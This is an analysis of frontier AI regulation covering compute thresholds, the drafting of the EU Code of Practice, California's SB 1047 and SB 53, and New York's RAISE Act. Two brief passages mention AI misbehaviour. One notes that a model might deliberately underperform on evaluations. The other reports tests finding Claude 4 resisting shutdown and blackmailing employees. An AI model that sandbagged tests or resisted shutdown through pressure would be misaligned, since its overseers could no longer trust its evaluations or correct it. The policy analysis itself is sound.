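Mistakes of this kind are easy to make because most well-known commercial developers don't disclose their training compute, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* points out. The number of models above 10^26 in late 2026 is also uncertain, because Epoch's list of named models ends in mid-2025. Epoch projects about 30 by the start of 2027, assuming training compute keeps growing at its past rate. Its cautious scenario gives about 10 and its aggressive one about 80.

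Individual estimates suggest that the largest training runs are well above the threshold. *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, includes a calculation for Anthropic's Mythos. About 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for three months at 40% capacity, would perform 1.3 × 10^27 operations, or thirteen times the threshold.

### A fixed threshold covers more models each year

A threshold above every existing model should be easier to adopt, because no company has to change a product it already sells. Developers can also work out before a training run whether the rule will apply. But a high threshold doesn't guarantee adoption. California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

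The stronger argument for such a threshold is that it covers more models over time without anyone amending the law. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI and divided it among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A given law would not cover all of these, since some developers will never offer their models in Europe or the United States.

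Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold of one tenth of the largest training run to date. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which a regulator could plan for, but the threshold would rise quickly. If the largest run grew fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 operations, it would reach 3.2 × 10^28 after three years, and the threshold would be 3.2 × 10^27. A new model trained with 10^27 operations would then be exempt, although it would probably be more capable than a 2025 model trained with the same amount, because training methods improve.

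The EU and California chose fixed numbers and told officials to review them. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission is to amend its threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler show why people could disagree even about whether to raise or lower a threshold. Better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let more small developers train capable models, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to exempt small developers. Cheaper chips strengthen the case for raising it, but they don't make a model at the threshold any less risky.

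California's instruction is more one-sided. In its yearly review, the Department of Technology must advise on how to define a frontier model "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the review as a response to "scope creep", in which more developers cross a fixed threshold as computing improves. The best argument for a fixed threshold is that its coverage grows over time, and the law will lose that benefit if the legislature responds by raising the threshold. Models covered one year could be exempt the next, without any finding that they had become safe.

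### Capable models that used less compute

California's threshold can exclude models that lawmakers themselves describe as frontier models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that September, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among "modern frontier models". Epoch estimates that training it used 3.4 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the 10^26 in the bill's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic also told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 model.

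GPT-5 may be a more important omission. It was among the most capable models available when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it probably used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, which Epoch's list puts at 6.4 × 10^25. If both estimates are right, GPT-5 was below California's threshold when the legislature passed SB 53 a month later. But the GPT-4.5 figure is rough, and Epoch's comparison of its cost with Grok 4's suggests the true figure could be higher.

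The cause was a change in how developers train models. Most of the compute used to go into pre-training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and only about a hundredth as much went into later refinement. From around September 2024, new refinement techniques for "reasoning models" let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. Developers could then match a model that would once have needed 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, using about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch expected the reduction to be temporary and the growth in training compute to resume.

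Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on what counts as training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, since refinement usually added about 1% to the total. Reasoning models have since made that advice outdated. California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and a recital of the AI Act also includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data. Epoch raises a harder case, in which a large model generates the data for a small one and it is unclear whether the small model's total should include the compute that trained the large one. California's definition doesn't mention this, but according to JD Supra, New York's original act covered models that developers had trained on a larger model's output at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

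Brookings reports a further concern that companies will deliberately stay just under the 10^26 threshold. Heim and Koessler think evasion is unattractive because using less compute generally makes a model less capable. Their argument is weaker now that GPT-5 has shown how much a developer can gain from a smaller training run.

Their main defence of compute thresholds is more modest. They call compute a crude proxy for risk and recommend it only as a first filter for models that regulators should examine more closely. The AI Act fits this use because officials can correct the filter's errors. The provider of a model above 10^25 can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds, including its capabilities and number of users. SB 53 has no equivalent. An earlier version let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered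 developer, but the legislature replaced that power with recommendations from the Department of Technology. A model below 10^26 therefore stays outside California's definition, however capable it is, unless the legislature changes the law.

### Thresholds in money

Lawmakers have combined compute thresholds with three different financial tests. SB 1047 used the model's training cost, covering models above 10^26 operations only if they had cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million for 5 × 10^26 operations, or about $100 million per 10^26. At that rate, the two conditions would have selected much the same models at first. As compute became cheaper, models just above 10^26 would have cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered them,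 so its coverage would have grown more slowly than under a compute threshold alone.

New York's original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. SB 53 instead defines a "large" frontier developer by annual revenue. The legislature raised that threshold from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the committee's analysis attributes to opponents' concerns. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies qualify. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations but revenue below the threshold must still report serious incidents, but its transparency report need contain only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and doesn't have to summarise any assessment of catastrophic risk.

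In 2026 New York replaced its spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. The change matters most for well-funded companies that have sold little so far. A start-up that spent $200 million training a frontier model and earned $20 million a year would have been a large developer under the original act but would not be under the amended one, even if its model were as capable as the market leader's.

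## The European drafting record: the Code of Practice and the technical standards

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model counts as having systemic risk must evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and give the model adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice supplies details that the Act omits, including how much testing is enough and which attackers the security must stop. Its drafters published three versions before the final one and explained many of their changes, so outsiders can see where the standard moved towards or away from what developers already did.

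The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting. In November 2024 they released the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024), which they called the result of a "preliminary review of existing best practices". They had only five weeks to prepare the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2024), going by the dates in *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Wolters Kluwer, 2025). The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) followed in March 2025. The final safety rules came out that July in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

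Around 1,000 stakeholders took part in the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). They sent the chairs 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs.

### Six measures across the four texts

| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
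|---|---|---|---|---|
| External assessment before release | "Sufficient" independent testing, with no amount given | Only for risks where the developer can't show that the model adds none, or lacks expertise | All identified risks, unless the model is similarly safe or safer | Each risk, unless the model is similarly safe or safer for that risk, or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator |
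| Performance indicators | Planned but mostly missing | Proposed for many measures | None | None |
| Listed risks | Six | Five | Four | Four |
| Whistleblower protection | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protection | Detailed duties taken from existing EU law | No retaliation, and a yearly reminder of any official mailbox | Examples of a healthy risk culture |
| Security of model weights | Level left open | RAND Security Level 3 | At least RAND Security Level 3 | A goal that the developer sets, covering at least insiders and non-state attackers |
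| "Similarly safe or safer" exemption | A general principle of less scrutiny for familiar models | Similarity counts as evidence of no added risk | A test with four criteria, including no higher benchmark scores | Applies risk by risk and tolerates minor increases in ability |

The six risks in the first draft were cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The chairs then merged automated research into loss of control, and in the third draft they made discrimination optional. The final text partly reverses this by requiring developers to draw up their own list of further risks and, in doing so, to consider threats to fundamental rights, including non-discrimination.

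In the second draft, the chairs published the considerations they had used to choose the risks. One was "established practice", meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown that they could assess some aspect of the risk. This form of anchoring spares developers from tests that nobody knows how to run, but it favours risks that companies already study. The chairs weighed it alongside considerations unrelated to practice, such as how quickly a harm spreads and whether anyone can reverse it.

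Losing the performance indicators mattered less than it might seem, because many of those in the second draft measured what companies had written down, such as the percentage of commitments for which a company's safety framework described a procedure. One measured whether a framework was "comparable in rigor, breadth, and depth" to those of developers with similar risks, so a weak framework would have passed if every framework in the industry were weak. By dropping the indicators, the chairs removed some useful numbers and also one of the clearest cases of anchoring in the drafts.

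The whistleblower provisions shrank more than any other measure in the table. The second draft required companies with more than 50 employees to have confidential reporting channels, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. The final text mentions protection from retaliation only as one example of what a healthy risk culture might include. Much of what was cut restated an EU directive that binds companies anyway. But in their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs listed whistleblower protection as a legal gap and asked the Commission's AI Office to open a dedicated reporting channel.

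The second and third drafts used a scale for the security of model weights from RAND, an American research organisation, that grades security by the attackers it should stop. Level 3 is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. The final code no longer requires a RAND level, but a developer's security goal must at least cover an attack by the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A developer has to prepare for attacks by states only if it expects them.

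The final code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is free. But the exemption makes the security requirement depend on other companies' releases. Suppose a developer protects a model that scores 80 on a capability scale, and the best downloadable model scores 75. If another company releases the weights of a model that scores 85, the code no longer requires the first developer to protect its own, even though nobody has found either model to be harmless.

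### Did the third draft strengthen external assessment?

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, warned that the third draft was moving "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, also thought the safeguards had been considerably diluted since the first draft, but its director, Gaia Marcus, welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to excuse themselves from independent assessment.

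The texts support Marcus on that point, provided the comparison is with the second draft. That draft required outside assessors for a risk only if the developer couldn't provide sufficient evidence that the model added no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. As evidence, the developer could offer similarity to an existing model or something else. The third draft made outside assessment the default for every risk the developer had identified. Except for models safely derived from an assessed one, a developer could avoid this only by showing that its model was similarly safe to, or safer than, another model that met several conditions. For instance, the developer had to know the other model well, and that model had to have no demonstrated material safety flaws.

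Four invented models show what these changes would mean in practice. Each cell gives the outside assessment that the developer would need before release.

| Model | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better at biology than any model on the market, otherwise like its predecessor | Biology | All identified risks | Biology |
| Scores slightly above its predecessor, with no material rise in any risk | None, if the developer can show this | All identified risks | None |
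| Equal to an assessed predecessor, from a developer with its own experts | None | None | None |
| Equal to an assessed predecessor, from a developer without the relevant experts | Risks it can't assess itself | None | None |

The third draft was the strictest for the two models that go beyond their predecessors, which are the most likely to bring new dangers. It was weaker than the second draft only for the developer without experts. Whether it was weaker than the first draft overall depends on what one values. The first draft had no explicit exemption, but it required "sufficient" testing "as appropriate", and a company could have argued that almost any amount was sufficient. The third draft exempted some models but set much clearer requirements for the rest.

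The final code then reversed part of this gain. The exemption now applies to each risk separately, and a developer may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. It may also proceed without outside evaluators if it can't find qualified ones, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The outside evaluators' task is also narrower. They only have to run model evaluations, which in the third draft were one part of assessing systemic risks.

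If a model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, its developer doesn't have to arrange external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards, publish a summary of its risk report or update that report every six months. If the reference model turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped. The exemption avoids repeating tests on near-identical products, but an error in judging one model can spread to each model that a developer compares with it.

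### Changes that followed lobbying and changes that resulted from it

When a company objects to a measure and the next draft drops it, the drafters may have been responding to the objection, but they may also have acted on legal advice, run short of time or changed their minds. The chairs explained many of their changes in the second and third drafts in accompanying notes. These notes are the best available evidence of influence because they come from the people who made the changes.

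Under the first draft of the Code of Practice, developers had to send the AI Office the same risk report they used internally to decide on a release. Respondents argued that this was onerous and could lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could study a risk. The chairs removed the requirement in the second draft, citing these arguments without saying which respondents made them.

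The timing of the report is a clearer case of developers' influence. The first draft required developers to send it before they released a model. The chairs say they made it due at release instead because developers worried that the earlier deadline would amount to asking for permission. The final code lets a developer acting in good faith submit an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 business days later, but the chairs don't attribute this further delay to developers' feedback.

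In a third case, the concession was temporary. The second draft required developers to check, six months after each release, whether they had followed their own framework. The chairs dropped this check from the third draft, explaining that many stakeholders, especially developers, expected too much paperwork for too little benefit. Under the final code, companies must again review whether they have followed their framework, at least once a year, and record any breaches and the reasons for them.

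Developers told the chairs that there were too few qualified external assessors, that a strict mandate could become a system of prior approval, and that the assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. Others insisted on mandatory testing before release. The second draft's conditions were a compromise, which the chairs presented as a response to both groups. The draft gave developers much of what they had asked for, but the result can't be credited to industry alone.

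The evidence that lobbying influenced the Code is weaker where no note exists. The chairs put RAND Security Level 3 into the second draft and wrote that they expected feedback on it. They kept the level in March and removed it by July. Lobbying may have caused the removal, but the sequence alone doesn't show that. The same is true of the final weakening of the whistleblower provisions, which their overlap with existing law could also explain.

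A submission in the German lobby register also objected, without success, that the access the code would give to evaluators went "far beyond the still-evolving norms". The submission was arguing for anchoring, since it compared the requirement with existing practice and didn't address whether evaluators need the access to find dangerous behaviour. Unless the similarly-safe exemption applies, the final code gives an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers. A developer generally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, whereas the second draft's proposed indicator had allowed 60 days.

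Critics of the process focus on who had access to the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor corporate lobbying, argued in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that model developers had structural advantages from the start, including the dedicated workshops, and used them to obtain a weaker code. Nemitz and Oueslati made a similar charge against American companies in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's own documents confirm that the workshops took place. In announcing the third draft, the Commission also mentioned extra workshops for civil society, but only as something the chairs planned.

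Unequal access is a fair complaint whatever its effect on the text, but it is incomplete evidence that the code became weaker. The chairs had a good reason to meet developers, who knew most about what was feasible. The notes show that developers won several specific changes, but the history of external assessment and evaluator access shows that they didn't get every change they sought.

The chairs describe the final text as the product of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and they call it the best framework of its kind in the world, though they were judging their own work. In their statement on the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in exceptional cases.

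### Consolidating practice or raising the bar

Marcus's broader criticism, which doesn't depend on lobbying, was that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and on voluntary promises they should already be keeping. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw considerable value in turning these into a shared standard, but it expected the code to work, for now, more as a compliance tool than as "a means of robustly raising the bar".

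This is a fair description of how the chairs began, since their first draft came from a review of existing practice. It fits some parts of the final text less well. If the submission in the German lobby register was right that the evaluator access went far beyond current norms, the code raised the standard on that point. The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, whereas the first two drafts only required companies to report without undue delay. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

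Even the parts of the European code that only codify existing practice can bind a company that later wants to do less. A developer must tell the AI Office about every update to its safety framework within five business days, explain the change, and keep the framework "at least state-of-the-art". A company that dropped a widely used safeguard could therefore be in breach even if it announced the change. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

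The code is limited because each company still writes much of the content of its own framework. The company decides which levels of capability count as risk tiers and what makes a risk acceptable, and it must justify these choices to the AI Office. Suppose one company will accept a 1% yearly chance of a certain disaster and another will accept 0.1%. Both can submit a complete, well-argued framework. The code sets no number that the AI Office could use to decide which of them is right, so its officials would have to challenge the first company's reasoning or compare it with its competitors'.

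### What "at least the state of the art" requires

The code's demand for the state of the art, which goes beyond best practice, is the strongest protection against a standard that copies developers' habits. The wording became more ambitious during drafting. In the second draft, a framework followed the state of the art if it used the best known procedures, taking into account other companies' published policies. The chairs added that a framework didn't need to be the most thorough or the most conservative. The final definition includes research that no company has yet put into practice.

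The difference between best practice and the state of the art matters when the best method comes from outside the industry. Suppose developers test whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Most use exam questions, but all accept that trials with real beginners are better, so the trials are best practice. A university then publishes a more accurate trial that no company has used. Under the code's definitions, that trial could be the state of the art, and a developer could have to adopt it even though none of its rivals has.

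The exception lets a developer use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule out the risk conclusively. A cheap test may be enough for a model that gets nearly all the exam questions wrong. But if the model gets most of them right, the developer still doesn't know whether it would help a real beginner, and needs to run the better trial. Developers therefore need the costly methods only for models that might be dangerous. Ruling out the risk conclusively is hard, though, because a low score can also mean that the testers failed to draw out the model's abilities or that the model deliberately underperformed. The final code requires developers to minimise both risks.

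The final code requires the framework to be state-of-the-art, along with the methods for evaluating models and for modelling and estimating risks. It requires safety measures to be "appropriate" and security measures to provide an "adequate" level of protection, whereas the third draft had required both to be state-of-the-art. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

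A developer must therefore measure risks with the most advanced methods, but it may be able to reduce them with the methods its competitors accept. Two other provisions narrow this gap. The principle that developers will often need at least the state of the art also applies to safeguards. Developers also agree not to proceed with a model unless its risks are acceptable, so best practice isn't enough if it leaves too much risk, although each developer sets its own criteria for what is acceptable.

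Best practice can fall if developers come to accept less, but the state of the art is harder to lower because published research remains available when companies stop using it. The state of the art can still rise, so the ratchet effect may give companies a reason to hold back better tests. The code tries to offset this by encouraging companies to share the cost of evaluations and by treating a cheaper method as progress if it is equally safe.

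Nobody has published an official list of methods that meet the definition. Developers must keep a record of why they relied on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and the AI Office can ask to see it. The chairs wanted the office to issue continuing guidance on how to comply as methods improve. Without that guidance, officials would have to decide case by case which methods are at the forefront, and much of their information would come from the companies they supervise.

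### Who signed, and who enforces the code

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary. Companies that sign can show they comply with the AI Act by following the code, which the Commission says will reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must prove compliance in another way.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 28 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Many of the others are small firms that may never build a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter may never apply to them. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act.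 The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list either.

The list of signatories can't show how far the code departs from existing practice. Most leading Western developers signed, and economic theory does predict quick acceptance of a standard that asks for little change. But they had a reason to sign even a more demanding code, because developers that didn't sign would have to prove compliance without an agreed method. Marcus also pointed out that testing, monitoring and transparency cost only a small fraction of what developers spend on computation to train such a model. Meta's refusal is equally hard to interpret, because the code also covers copyright, on which developers had other reasons to object.

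The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to enforce them, which include requesting information, accessing models and ordering recalls, were to begin a year later. By early December 2026 the Commission had therefore held those powers for four months, which is too short to judge how strictly it will use them. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

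The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. If the Commission caught one breach in twenty and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €30 million per breach. A company that cared only about money would then take any shortcut that saved it more than that. Detection therefore matters as much as the size of the fine. The chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and complained that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier.

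### The delayed standards for high-risk systems

The code may be temporary. In the third draft, the chairs described it as a possible bridge until Europe adopts a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a recognised standards body writes at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The AI Act relies on harmonised standards most heavily for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit.

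The Commission gave the task of writing the technical standards to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, whose joint committee on AI is called JTC 21. National standards bodies nominate the committee's experts, many of whom work for companies with an interest in the outcome. In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. Companies can pay staff to spend years in technical meetings, which few civil society groups can afford. Companies also employ many of the people who know how the systems work, so excluding them would make the standards worse. The concern is that such a committee will tend to write standards that match what its members' employers already do.

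The committee has also been slow. It missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until the standards and other support were ready. Under the proposal, the duties would start no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

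The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argued in 2026 that companies' own documents become the standard by default. The Act's structure shows how this could happen. A company that sells a high-risk system must prepare technical documentation listing the harmonised standards it has followed. If it hasn't followed any, it must describe the solutions it chose instead. For most kinds of high-risk system, the company also carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

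The Act requires software for ranking job applicants to have an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure. Without a harmonised standard, a company selling such software might pick its own way of measuring accuracy, decide that 85% is enough, and explain why in its documentation, while three competitors choose 80%, 84% and 88%. An official who later examined one of these products would have no independent figure to compare it with, and could most easily check whether the company's choice was far from the others. A product at 80% may look slightly weak and one at 88% good, although nobody has worked out how many qualified applicants either would wrongly reject. Courts face a related problem when they consider industry custom in negligence cases.

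Regulators and courts could still prevent this outcome. The Act's requirements bind companies whether or not a standard exists, so an authority or a court can reject a company's documentation as inadequate. The Commission can also adopt its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies fail to deliver. But both routes require officials to form a view of what is good enough that is independent of the companies. Postponing the duties spares companies from having to comply without standards, but if officials don't form that view, it will also give the companies' own practices more time to become established before anyone checks them against the risk.

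## The American drafting record: from SB 1047 to the federal bills

The European code started from a review of companies' practice and in places went beyond it. California moved in the opposite direction, from stricter requirements toward existing practice. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. After the governor vetoed it, lawmakers passed SB 53, whose supporters argued that it required little beyond what large developers already did. New York and Illinois have since enacted related laws, and two federal proposals would displace the laws of all three states.

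### What California dropped between the two bills

SB 1047 would have required the developer of a very large model to write a safety protocol before training and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen developers. The bill would also have banned releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to a July 2025 summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The ban didn't refer to what other developers did, so a company that released an unreasonably risky model would have broken the law even if all its competitors had done the same.

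In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out a "trust but verify" approach and recommended more transparency about companies' safety practices, reporting of serious incidents and stronger whistleblower protection.

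SB 53 was meant to carry out those recommendations, but it too became weaker before it passed. The table compares SB 1047 with SB 53 as the Assembly committee amended it in July 2025 and as the legislature passed it in September.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write and implement it before training | Publish it, describing tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | Publish it, describing how the developer "approaches" ten subjects |
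| Dangerous models | No release or use at an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Explain any decision to release a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Summarise risk assessments and their results |
| Shutdown | Keep the ability to shut models down | Disclose whether the ability exists | No duty |
| Outside audits | Required | Yearly from 2030, against the developer's own plan | None, but describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
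| Risks from internal use | The ban covers use as well as release | Publish assessments | Send summaries to the state in confidence |

The legislature also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the changes since July to opponents' concerns but doesn't link specific cuts to specific opponents. A few changes made the bill stricter. The final text lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50, and it explicitly requires developers to comply with their own plans.

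Several large developers already performed the two main duties that survived, publishing a safety framework and publishing test results with each new model. Supporters cited this in the bill's favor, calling its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing" in a letter that the state Senate's floor analysis reproduces.

Other parts of SB 53 were new. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. No company can have been filing these reports already, because the state had no system for receiving them. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

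However, there will probably be few incident reports. In the July version, any theft of a model's weights was a critical safety incident. In the final version, a theft counts only if it leads to death or injury, so if criminals copied a developer's most dangerous model, the developer might have nothing to report until the criminals hurt someone with it.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it, calling it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislature had also passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it. Staying close to existing practice probably helped SB 53 get his signature, but by then he also had the expert report he had asked for, and the two influences are hard to separate.

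### How SB 53 makes a company's own text enforceable

The law works in five steps:

1. A large developer writes a framework that covers the ten subjects. They include how it sets capability thresholds, when it applies safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to incidents.
2. It publishes the framework. It may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed and why.
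3. When it releases a new model, it publishes a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under the framework.
4. It must follow the framework. If it doesn't, it faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.
5. It reviews the framework at least once a year. It can make a material change at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run a trial with real beginners before releasing any model that scores above 80% on a biology exam. A new model scores 85%, and the trial would take two months. The developer would break its framework and could be fined if it skipped the trial, unless it first raised the threshold to 90%. It needs nobody's approval to do that, and the public may not learn of the change for up to 30 days, by which time the model could already be in use.

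The main deterrent against such a change is embarrassment. A developer also can't lie about what it has done, because SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The law protects safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has kept every promise it published. But SB 53 doesn't ban unreasonably risky models, so the Attorney General would have no such ban to enforce.

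One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The act doesn't list these practices or appoint anyone to identify them. A developer could plausibly meet the duty by writing that it reads its competitors' frameworks each year and adopts what it finds suitable. The act also encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice. In effect, the regulated companies decide what the consensus is, and each decides how much of it to adopt.

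The fine is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. If the state detected one breach in four and always obtained the maximum fine, a company that cared only about money would break its framework whenever doing so saved more than $250,000. Delaying a major model by one day could cost the company more than that.

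Enforcement also gives developers a reason to promise less. A specific promise such as "We will run a trial with at least 50 beginners before release" is easy to check and therefore easy to break, while a vague one such as "We will use appropriate methods to assess biological risk" is almost impossible to break. Before SB 53, a company that broke the specific promise risked only some embarrassment, but now it can also be fined. A minimum level of detail would reduce this problem, and the July text came closer to setting one.

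### Arguments over codifying existing practice

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what leading developers already did and stop them from retreating under competitive pressure. It also contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" that it said had plagued SB 1047. Testing methods change quickly, so a test written into a statute could be out of date within a year. A law that requires only disclosure avoids this problem, but it also sets no minimum for the tests.

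Requiring all large developers to disclose their testing also makes competition fairer. KQED's *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* quotes a description of SB 53's testing disclosures as "something that Anthropic actually already does". It also reports that Anthropic's tests found Claude 4 resisting shutdown and blackmailing employees. A company that publishes such results attracts alarming headlines, while a rival that keeps quiet may look safer. If every large developer has to publish, being honest is less of a disadvantage. This holds even for a company that already published everything, because the law changes what its rivals do.

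The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published a fuller defence a year after the law passed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the dilemma that governments may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold much of the expertise, so under the law they design their own safety practices and publish the reasoning, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then use what they learn to write better rules.

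This arrangement relies more on trust than on verification. SB 53 doesn't require audits or require any official to repeat a company's tests. The state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff to review incident reports and enforce an earlier version of the bill. Singer and colleagues themselves write that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They call the law a critical first step and argue that it shouldn't be the last.

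Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, had co-led the governor's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the state office that receives SB 53's reports, and one of the advisers has moved to OpenAI. The case for gathering evidence doesn't depend on who makes it, but several of these people had an interest in the approach succeeding.

Business groups resisted even this lighter bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. Some critics of such laws argue that there is still too little evidence of danger to justify rules that could slow innovation. Even light duties create work, since lawyers must check every public statement and staff must prepare regular reports. That work seems minor for a company with more than $500 million in revenue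 that already publishes a framework. The burden is a stronger objection when several states impose similar duties with different deadlines and definitions.

Initial compliance was prompt, as economic theory predicts when a standard is close to existing practice. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish its compliance plan, which it did in December 2025, before the law took effect.

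### New York's amendments and Illinois's audits

New York's drafting record resembles California's, except that the governor negotiated changes instead of vetoing the bill. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amended act drops the ban and lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

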